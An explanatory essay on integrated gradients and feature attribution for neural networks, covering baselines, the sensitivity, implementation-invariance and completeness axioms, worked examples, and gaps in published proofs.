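# Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness: the axioms behind integrated gradients

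## Attribution, baselines and gradients

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to the output. A feature might be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a question or an entry in a credit file. Dozens of attribution methods exist for neural networks, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed choosing a method by axioms, conditions that any acceptable method should meet. The resulting method, integrated gradients, averages a network's gradient along a straight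 line between two inputs.

### Scoring one prediction

For attribution, a network is a function F that takes n numbers, the features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, one brightness value per pixel. A classifier returns a number for every class, so F stands for the output of the single class being explained. That output can be a raw score or a probability, because the last step of most classifiers converts raw class scores into probabilities. Sundararajan and colleagues let F range from 0 to 1, as a probability does. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on visualising image classifiers, preferred the raw score, since the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

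An attribution for the prediction F(x) is a list of n scores, (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. Suppose a network sets insurance premiums from credit files, and one applicant's premium is high. She may want to know how much of it is due to two missed payments and how much to a short credit history. An attribution gives her a score for each entry in the file.

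Attribution scores describe how a network makes its predictions, which may not match how the world works. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a date, or yes/no. For the question of whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, their scores identified the word "charles" as a trigger for the yes/no class. The name is a poor reason to expect a yes/no answer, but if the network does rely on it, a high score is the correct attribution and is useful to whoever has to fix the network.

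### The linear case

Attribution is easiest where the model is a weighted sum. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, so the model predicts $115,000. If she wants to know where to put her next dollar, the coefficients are enough to show that a dollar in x₂ returns about ten times as much as a dollar in x₁. If she wants to know where the $115,000 came from, the coefficients alone are misleading, because she holds so little of x₂. The natural approach is to multiply each coefficient by the amount invested, which gives $105,000 for x₁ and $10,000 for x₂. (The paper prints $1,000 for x₂, which is a slip, since the two amounts should add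 up to $115,000.) The two questions therefore rank the investments in opposite order. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes how the output would respond to a small change, and global if it describes how much each feature contributed to the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues base their approach to attribution in networks on a common practice for linear models. They observe that practitioners regularly inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value when debugging these models.

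If the investor will also receive a $20,000 pension payment whatever she does with her savings, then C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ + 20,000. The constant is a bias term, meaning that it adds to the output without depending on any feature. The predicted capital is now $135,000, but the two scores still add up to $115,000. It would be odd to attribute the remaining $20,000 to either investment. The scores add up to exactly the difference between her capital with the investments and her capital without them.

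### Why a contribution needs a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with the outcome in which the cause is absent. For example, saying that missed payments raised a premium implies that the premium would have been lower without them. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent feature, because each of its n inputs must hold some number, so someone has to choose the numbers that stand for absence. These numbers form the baseline x′, a complete reference input against which the method explains the prediction at x. An attribution therefore depends on both inputs and is written A_F(x, x′).

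Leave-one-out, the most literal use of a baseline, sets one feature xᵢ to its baseline value x′ᵢ, keeps the others fixed, and measures how much the network's output changes. In a linear model with coefficients wᵢ this gives wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is coefficient times value when the baseline is zero. The investor could also compare herself with a sister who put $100,000 into x₁ and nothing into x₂. Against that baseline x₁ scores zero and x₂ scores $10,000. Only the baseline has changed; her savings and the model are the same as before.

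When features interact, the baseline can also change how integrated gradients divides the output among them. Sarpong and Commey take the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input. They consider each result valid relative to its baseline. A heat map is therefore hard to interpret when it is published without its baseline.

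For images, the usual baseline is the black image, with every pixel at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output itself. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal. A picture of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but it would make a bad baseline because its own peculiarities would affect the attributions. An image of random noise also meets the no-signal requirement, though they find that black may give cleaner pictures.

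The usual baseline for text is harder to justify than the black image used for image networks. A text network first converts each word into a list of numbers, the word's embedding, and the common baseline sets all of these to zero. No actual word has that embedding, whereas a black image is at least a picture someone could take. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

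DeepLIFT, a rival method that also works by comparison, calls the baseline the "reference". In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) leave the choice of reference to domain knowledge, guided by the question "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use zeros, the background value of those images. For DNA sequences, where a row of zeros would not correspond to any letter, they use the expected background frequencies of the four letters, or they shuffle the sequence several times and average the results. Methods that multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ give a black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, however the network uses that pixel. Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels are features like any others in an image model.

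### Units, gradients and the chain rule

A neural network consists of weighted sums with nonlinear functions between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias and passes the total, z, through one of these functions. The most common in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(z, 0), meaning z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bias sets the point at which the unit switches on. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU with one input and a bias of −10 returns zero until the input reaches 10, then rises one for one with the input. Training sets the weights and biases, and attribution does not change them.

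The gradient of F at a point is the list of its n partial derivatives, one for each feature. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients and is the same at every point. In a ReLU network, it depends on the point, because a ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and slope 0 when its input is negative. At exactly zero, software sets the slope by convention, usually to 0.

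A small network makes this concrete. Let it have two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

F = 3h₁ + 2h₂

At the input (1, 2) the totals are 4 and −1, so h₁ = 4, h₂ = 0 and F = 12. We can find ∂F/∂x₂ with the chain rule, dz/dx = dz/dy · dy/dx, where z depends on y and y depends on x. When several routes lead from a feature to the output, we multiply the derivatives along each route and add the products. The route through h₁ contributes 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 (weight into the output, slope of the ReLU, weight on x₂). The route through h₂ contributes 2 × 0 × (−1) = 0, because that ReLU is off. So ∂F/∂x₂ = 6, and the same method gives ∂F/∂x₁ = 3.

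Backpropagation does this calculation in an efficient order. It starts at the output and moves towards the inputs one layer at a time, multiplying as it goes. It computes the factor for each hidden unit once and reuses it for every feature that feeds into that unit. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the chain rule as all that readers need to understand it. People mostly know backpropagation from training, where it differentiates the network's error with respect to the weights. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which documents a software package for attribution methods, explains that attribution differentiates the chosen output with respect to the inputs. Attribution can reuse the training code nearly unchanged.

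One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every feature, while leave-one-out needs a separate run of the network for each feature, or 10,000 runs for a 100 by 100 pixel image. Ancona and colleagues report that methods that alter the input can take hours for a single image.

### Gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to extend the linear case to networks. They reasoned that near a given input, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose coefficients are the gradient at that input. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the derivative and displayed the result as a "saliency map", which shows the pixels where a small change would affect the class score most. For the network above, the linear model near (1, 2) is 3x₁ + 6x₂ − 3, which is exact as long as the active ReLU stays on and the other stays off.

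A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. To estimate how much each feature contributed to the output, one multiplies its gradient by its value, which gives gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. Zero is therefore the implicit baseline. To use another baseline x′, one multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead.

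On a linear model this is hard to improve on. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, leave-one-out and a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation (a family of rules that pass the output score back through the layers) all coincide there. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) has a more general result: on a linear model, any method that meets three of the usual axioms, completeness, sensitivity and linearity, is exactly gradient times input. (Beware that "sensitivity" also names an unrelated property in this literature, how much an explanation changes when someone slightly perturbs the input, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed to measure and *DocXEval* (2026) still uses to grade explanations.)

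In a network the methods can give different results, as the small example shows. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 12. Setting x₁ to zero does lower the output by 3, from 12 to 9. But setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, from 12 to 2, because h₂ switches on once x₂ falls below 1 and adds 2 to the output. The gradient at (1, 2) does not reflect h₂, which is off at that point. The error is modest here, but with other weights the gradient can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole change in output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan began from this defect.

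## The case for choosing a method by axioms

### Why not simply test the methods?

The obvious way to choose between attribution methods is to test them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tried this in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, four months before they published the axioms, by running a deletion test on a 22-layer image classifier. The test ranks an image's pixels by their attribution scores, removes the highest-ranked ones and records how far the class score falls. If the attribution has found the pixels that matter, the fall should be large. They took 150 randomly chosen photographs and removed 5,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in each, 100 at a time. Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the class score more than removing those that the plain gradient ranked highest.

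The researchers warned readers about the pixel-deletion test even though their own method had done best on it. A photograph with thousands of pixels missing may resemble nothing in the network's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. A large drop may therefore reflect how the network handles damaged pictures, so it is only weak evidence that the attribution was right.

Another common test measures what share of the attribution falls inside boxes that people have drawn around the objects in photographs. The test assumes that the network recognises an object by the object itself. But a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, and an attribution that correctly gives weight to the leaf will then score badly.

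When an attribution looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the network is using the wrong features or the attribution method is inaccurate. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those background regions, the score rose slightly to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient was at fault. This was itself a deletion test, and a more convincing one than usual, because damage to the picture cannot explain a score that holds steady. It was still not conclusive. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one changes nothing, even though the two together account for all of the output.

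In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. An axiom covers every function, input and baseline, so a proof can establish that a method satisfies it, and a single counterexample can show that it does not. The counterexample can be a function of one or two variables, simple enough to work out by hand. Any fault must then lie with the method, not with something odd the network learned or a picture that was too damaged.

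Economists had worked this way for decades. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties must divide the total cost of a shared project, which depends on how much each of them demands. Theorists state the conditions for an acceptable division, then find the formulas that meet them. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

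### The two sensitivity axioms

Suppose a method gives the scores (a₁, …, aₙ) to the input x against the baseline x′. The axiom that did most to motivate the new method is this:

Sensitivity(a): if x and x′ differ in feature i only, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0.

Sensitivity requires that if only one feature changes and the output changes too, that feature gets some of the credit. This comes from the same ordinary idea of blame that led to the baseline. When two cases differ in only one respect, nothing else can be responsible for the difference in outcome. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treat the axiom's appeal as self-evident in *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog that explained their paper to a wider audience. Their example is min(x, 5) with baseline 0 and input 8. The output rises from 0 to 5, so x must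 get a non-zero score, but the function is flat at 8 and its gradient there is zero.

The axiom is quite weak. It applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature, whereas a photograph usually differs from a black image in thousands of pixels. It also accepts any nonzero score, so for min(x, 5) both 0.001 and −40 would pass.

Summaries sometimes overstate the sensitivity axiom. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes sensitivity as requiring a non-zero score for every feature the model depends on. Integrated gradients does not meet that condition. In the earlier example of x₁·x₂ with the baseline (1, 0), x₁ scored zero although the function depends on it.

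The companion axiom concerns features that play no part:

Sensitivity(b): if F does not depend on feature i, so that changing xᵢ alone never changes the output, then aᵢ = 0.

A feature that never makes a difference gets no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as the natural complement of Sensitivity(a), which requires credit for features that did make a difference. The word "never" is essential. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) writes the condition as ∂F/∂xᵢ = 0 without adding that this must hold at every point. If it had to hold only at the input, the axiom would give x a score of zero in the min(x, 5) example, which Sensitivity(a) forbids.

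A respectable method can violate even an axiom as seemingly obvious as Sensitivity(b). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example, in which the function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), with equal probability. Shapley values introduce the features in every possible order and average the change that each feature makes to the output. This requires an output for when only x₂ is known, and one proposal is to use the average output over all data with that value of x₂. Since x₂ equals x₁ in the data, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from ½ to 1. Therefore, at the input (1, 1), x₂ gets the same score as x₁, ¼, because the two are correlated, even though the function doesn't use x₂.

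### Implementation invariance

The next axiom compares networks with each other:

Implementation invariance requires that if two networks F and G satisfy F(x) = G(x) for every x, then their attributions satisfy A_F(x, x′) = A_G(x, x′) for every input x and baseline x′.

Implementation invariance requires that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Such networks are easy to make. In the small network from the previous section, F = 3h₁ + 2h₂, we can double the weights and the bias inside h₁ and halve its output weight from 3 to 1.5. The output stays the same because 1.5 · ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) equals 3 · ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) at every point.

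Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for implementation invariance. First, attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to whatever lies between them. Second, a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent its function, so training can produce different weights that compute the same thing, depending on its random starting values. They think it undesirable for the explanation to vary with those starting values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that without the axiom the scores may carry information about the network's architecture.

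Implementation invariance can exclude only methods that start from the network itself, with its layers and weights, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is pointless as a statement about functions, since two functionally equivalent networks are the same function, which can have only one explanation. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define attribution methods on functions, so every method in their framework satisfies the axiom automatically.

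### Completeness, and the number of axioms

Completeness concerns the total of the scores:

Completeness: a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness means that the scores add up to the whole change in output from the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" presents it as a sanity check that a method neither over-attributes nor under-attributes. Scores from removing features one at a time can do either, depending on how the features interact. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the baseline is zero for both. The outputs of min(x₁, x₂) and max(x₁, x₂) both change from 0 to 1, so complete scores would add up to 1 for each function. With min, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to 2. With max, removing either one changes nothing, so the scores add up to 0.

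Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most valuable when the output matters as a number. If a network predicts an insurance premium in dollars, complete scores are also in dollars and add up to the difference between the predicted premium and the baseline premium. If the network only has to pick the most likely label, people may care only about the order of the scores, and the case for completeness is weaker. The designers of DeepLIFT and LRP had already asked for a similar property, so completeness could not be used as an argument against those methods.

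The abstract of the 2017 paper names only two axioms as "fundamental", Sensitivity (meaning Sensitivity(a)) and Implementation Invariance. Completeness appears later as a property of integrated gradients that strengthens Sensitivity(a). Sensitivity(b) belongs to a further stage of the argument, along with the linearity and symmetry conditions. Many accounts, however, credit the paper with three axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, for example, names completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance.

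Other papers count the axioms differently. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* attributes six axioms to the paper. Janzing and colleagues list five, and their "sensitivity" is Sensitivity(b). When a writer claims that a method "satisfies sensitivity", readers have to check which axiom the writer means, because the plain gradient satisfies Sensitivity(b) but fails Sensitivity(a).

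### How the axioms lead to the formula

Sundararajan and colleagues reach their method by elimination, starting with the gradient. The gradient satisfies implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on how the output changes near a point. Backpropagation passes through the hidden units, but by the chain rule it gives the same answer as differentiating the whole function directly. However, the gradient fails Sensitivity(a), because the function may be flat at the input even though it rose between the baseline and the input.

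DeepLIFT and LRP satisfy sensitivity because they compare the network's activity at the input with its activity at a reference, so a flat stretch near the input cannot hide an earlier rise. But they pass these finite differences back through the network one layer at a time, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences. When several inputs to a unit change at once, there is no single correct way to divide the change in its output among them. Each method needs a rule for doing this at each unit, so its result can depend on how the network splits the calculation into units, which violates implementation invariance.

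The authors wanted to keep what was good about both approaches. A method could cover the whole distance from the baseline to the input, as DeepLIFT does, while using only derivatives of F, as the gradient does. Their earlier experiments suggested how. They took thirty randomly chosen photographs and raised the brightness of each from zero (a black image) to its actual value. In every case the score for the predicted class levelled off before the end, and for most of the photographs it had done so by a fifth of full brightness. The large gradients were at the dim end, where the score was still rising. They therefore proposed to add up the gradients along the entire line:

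IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline at α = 0 to the input at α = 1. For a photograph and a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The partial derivative is the rate at which the output responds to feature i at each point. Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of that rate along the line. Multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the change in feature i from baseline to input, converts the rate into an amount, just as multiplying average speed by travel time gives distance. Gradient times input has the same form but uses the rate at the input instead of the average rate.

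For min(x, 5) with baseline 0 and input 8, the derivative is 1 until x reaches 5, five eighths of the way along the path, and 0 after that. Its average is ⅝, and multiplying by 8 gives a score of 5, which equals the whole change in output.

For the small network from the previous section, with the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, 2α). The total inside h₁ is 5α − 1, so that unit switches on a fifth of the way along and stays on. The total inside h₂ is −α, so it never switches on. The average derivative is therefore four fifths of 3 for x₁ and four fifths of 6 for x₂. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 2, gives scores of 2.4 and 9.6, which add up to 12, the network's output. Gradient times input gave 3 and 12, which add up to 15.

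The same example shows a limitation of the formula. The unit h₂ switches on when x₂ alone is set to zero, but it has no effect on the integrated gradients scores because it is off at every point on the line. The scores depend only on the function's behaviour along that line.

The formula is easy to compute. The code in the post on Unofficial Google Data Science makes fifty copies of an image at evenly spaced brightness levels, averages their gradients and multiplies the result by the image. This takes about fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient, but far less than leave-one-out needs for an image.

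Sundararajan and colleagues had the formula for integrated gradients in 2016, before they set out the axioms. They had worked it out from the flattening of the score, and in the same paper they noted that the attributions add up and do not depend on the implementation. Their later paper turned these advantages into requirements. This order of events does not affect whether the requirements are reasonable, but integrated gradients deserves little extra credit for meeting them, because Sundararajan and colleagues already had the method when they drew them up.

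### Why integrated gradients meets the axioms

Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance because its formula uses only the input, the baseline and the partial derivatives of F, which depend only on the values of F. Two networks with the same output at every point have the same derivatives wherever derivatives exist, so they have the same scores. The method also satisfies Sensitivity(b). If F does not depend on xᵢ, its derivative with respect to xᵢ is zero along the whole line, so the average derivative and the score are also zero.

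The words "wherever derivatives exist" matter in one case that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe. Take max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Every point on the line between them has x₁ = x₂, where the function has a crease and no partial derivatives, so the integral does not exist. Software still returns scores, because it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. If the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the scores are (0, 1), and if it computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, they are (1, 0). Two functionally equivalent networks therefore get opposite explanations. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies only where the integral exists, and it is unusual for the whole line to lie on a crease. But the invariance is a property of the mathematical formula, and a program that computes it can lose that property in such cases.

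Completeness holds because adding up a function's rates of change along a line recovers the total change. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness. Suppose the input and the baseline differ only in feature i. Every other feature has a score of zero because its factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero. By completeness the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so aᵢ must equal F(x) − F(x′), which is nonzero if the outputs differ. Completeness also fixes the size of the score, which Sensitivity(a) leaves open, so for min(x, 5) the score must be 5.

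Sundararajan and colleagues state more simply that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is not true of attribution methods in general. The argument also needs unchanged features to score zero, and completeness does not guarantee this. For example, a method that always attributes the entire change in output to feature 1 is complete. But if F = x₂ and only x₂ differs from the baseline, the method gives x₂ a score of zero, which violates Sensitivity(a).

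More sensible methods can fail in the same way. Suppose we add up the gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 0) along a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) instead of a straight line. For F = x₁x₂ − x₁, the output changes from 0 to −1, and only x₁ differs between the start and the end. Along the detour, however, x₁ contributes +1 through the product and −1 through the second term, so its score is 0 and x₂ gets the whole change of −1. The scores are complete, but they violate Sensitivity(a) because the path moves x₂ away from its baseline value and back again. A path on which no feature reverses direction, such as the straight line, avoids the problem.

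### Other methods that meet the axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that integrated gradients is certainly not the only method to satisfy Sensitivity and Implementation Invariance. Leave-one-out satisfies both. If the input and baseline differ in one feature, that feature's score is the whole change in output, and since the calculation uses only outputs, equivalent networks get equal scores. Leave-one-out also satisfies Sensitivity(b), and of the axioms above it fails only completeness. Many methods satisfy all four axioms, because integrating gradients along any path from baseline to input on which no feature reverses direction gives such a method.

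"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" adds linearity and symmetry to narrow the choice of methods further. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues showed with a counterexample that the published argument for the uniqueness of integrated gradients fails, because it relies on a cost-sharing theorem about functions that never decrease, whereas a network's output can decrease. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved that integrated gradients is the only method to meet certain other sets of conditions. One set consists of linearity, Sensitivity(b), completeness and "symmetric monotonicity", which says roughly that a feature with a larger derivative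 all the way from baseline to input must not get a smaller score per unit of change. They still doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and expect that other properties, suitable in other contexts, would favour a different method.

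## Completeness: why the scores add up

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that its scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof is short, but it has a gap for functions with creases, and ReLU networks have many of them.

### The proof

Take an input x and a baseline x′ and follow the output along the straight line between them. The output then depends on a single number, α, which runs from 0 to 1:

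g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

At the start of the line, g(0) = F(x′), and at the end, g(1) = F(x), so the change we want to explain is g(1) − g(0).

As α grows, all the features move at once, each at its own constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule multiplies each feature's rate by the output's response to that feature and adds up the products:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each partial derivative here refers to the point on the line at α. The fundamental theorem of calculus states that integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). We can integrate the sum one term at a time, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ moves outside the integral because it does not depend on α:

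F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

Each term on the right is the integrated gradients score of one feature, which proves completeness. The same argument works for other paths, including the detour from the previous section, except that the features then change at varying rates, so those rates stay inside the integral.

Suppose F = x₁·x₂, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). The points on the line between them are (2α, 3α), so the output along the line is 6α², which grows at the rate 12α. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α, and x₁ moves at rate 2, so x₁ contributes 6α to the growth. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α, and x₂ moves at rate 3, so x₂ also contributes 6α. Integrating 6α from 0 to 1 gives 3, so the scores are (3, 3), and they add up to the output, 6.

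The two features get the same score although one is larger than the other. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that when a function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. In x₁·x₂ both exponents are 1, so the scores are equal. For x₁²·x₂ at the same input, the output is 12, and the scores are 8 for x₁ and 4 for x₂.

### Leave-one-out and interactions

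Leave-one-out gives a different answer for x₁·x₂ at (2, 3). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so x₁ scores 6, and x₂ scores 6 for the same reason. The scores add up to 12, twice the output. Yet leave-one-out satisfies both Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, as the previous section showed, so a method can satisfy those axioms without being complete. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for methods that give unchanged features a score of zero, so among those methods it is the strictly stronger axiom.

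For two features, the size of the error has a simple formula. Define the interaction as

I = F(x₁, x₂) − F(x′₁, x₂) − F(x₁, x′₂) + F(x′₁, x′₂)

The two leave-one-out scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′) + I. In the product, I is 6 because neither feature has any effect without the other. Leave-one-out credits each feature with the whole joint effect, so the sum counts it twice.

The interaction is negative when one feature can substitute for the other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is x₁ + x₂ until that sum reaches 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At the input (1, 1), setting either feature to zero leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero even though the output rose from 0 at the baseline to 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½, because the output rises over the first half of the line and is flat over the second half.

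No method with one score per feature can avoid this conflict. Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which is different from the Sensitivity axiom. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the drop in output when all n are set to the baseline together. Leave-one-out satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and completeness is the case where n is the total number of features. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), Sensitivity-1 requires a score of 6 for each feature, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to total 6. Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, leave-one-out and the other methods they compare satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

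They also drew 100 random groups of features of each size from an input and correlated the sum of each group's scores with the actual drop in output when that group was removed. Leave-one-out did best for very small groups and worse as the groups grew, and they recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing the joint effect of many features. They saw the same pattern when they deleted pixels from a handwritten zero in order of score. Deleting by leave-one-out scores lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions integrated gradients had lowered it more. The value of completeness therefore depends partly on whether the user cares about the effects of single features or of many features together.

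### When the line runs along a crease

The chain rule step requires F to be differentiable along the line, but a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". They mean that F is continuous and that the points where its partial derivatives jump have measure zero, so they fill no volume in the input space. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition.

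The condition is too weak. It lets the function be non-differentiable on a set of points with zero volume, and a line has zero volume, so the whole path from baseline to input can lie in that set. This happened with max(x₁, x₂) in the previous section, where the partial derivatives did not exist along the path and there were no scores to add up.

Completeness can also fail when all the partial derivatives exist along the line. Let F be the median of three numbers, which a ReLU network can compute, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1). Every point on the line consists of three equal numbers. Changing only one of them doesn't change the median, so all three partial derivatives are zero along the whole line, and so are all three scores. But the output rises from 0 to 1. The chain rule fails here because a partial derivative describes the effect of changing one feature alone, and all three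 change together along this line. The median meets the 2017 condition, so the proposition is not quite true as printed.

Lundstrom and colleagues put the condition on the path itself. They define the method only where the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path, which rules out the maximum but still allows the median. Their theorem about networks with ReLU and max units needs a stronger condition. They first prove that the box between the baseline and the input consists of an open region where the network is smooth and a boundary of measure zero. They then require that the path touch this boundary only on a negligible set of points. This rules out the median too, and it is enough for the proof above because the output of such a network cannot jump where the path crosses the boundary.

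The scores a program returns for a ReLU network still add up when the line lies on a crease. The slope the program uses for a ReLU does not affect the total along any stretch where that ReLU's input stays at exactly zero, because the input is not changing there. The two pairs of scores for the maximum, (0, 1) and (1, 0), both add up to 1, so checking the total does not expose the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn study a smoothed ReLU with the corner at zero rounded off. With this version, both networks give ½ to each feature. Their theorem that smoothed scores approach the original ones applies only when almost all of the line avoids the creases.

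A whole line lies on a crease only through an exact coincidence among the features, but lines close to a crease also cause trouble. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x₁ − x₂| with the baseline (0, 0). At the input (1, 1.01) the scores are −1 and 1.01, and at (1, 0.99) they are 1 and −0.99. (The paper prints the first feature's scores with the wrong signs.) In both cases the scores correctly add up to the output, 0.01, but a tiny change in the input has reversed their signs.

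### What a correct total is good for

Complete scores are in the units of the output, so we can read their sum over any group of features as the group's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. Because the scores are complete, the remaining 57% must belong to the features of the individual atoms.

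Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, use this additivity to measure how much each brain region contributed to the correlation between a network's predictions and the true values. They trained the network to predict the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of a person looking at it, recorded at nearly 40,000 points on the visual cortex. The correlation between predicted and true contrast was 0.56.

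The correlation between the predictions and the true values is the average product of their deviations from their means, divided by both standard deviations. Completeness means that each prediction equals the sum of its scores plus a constant. The constant drops out because the deviations of the true values average zero. This leaves a sum with one term for each point on the cortex, and the terms for a region add up to that region's share of the correlation of 0.56.

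Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that completeness also gives meaning to the signs and sizes of the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside them, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion.

A negative score does not necessarily mean that a feature makes the prediction worse. In the brain study, the region V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, had strongly positive scores, and its neighbours V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen think it more likely that V2 and V3 correct for overestimates that come from V1 than that the network would predict better without them.

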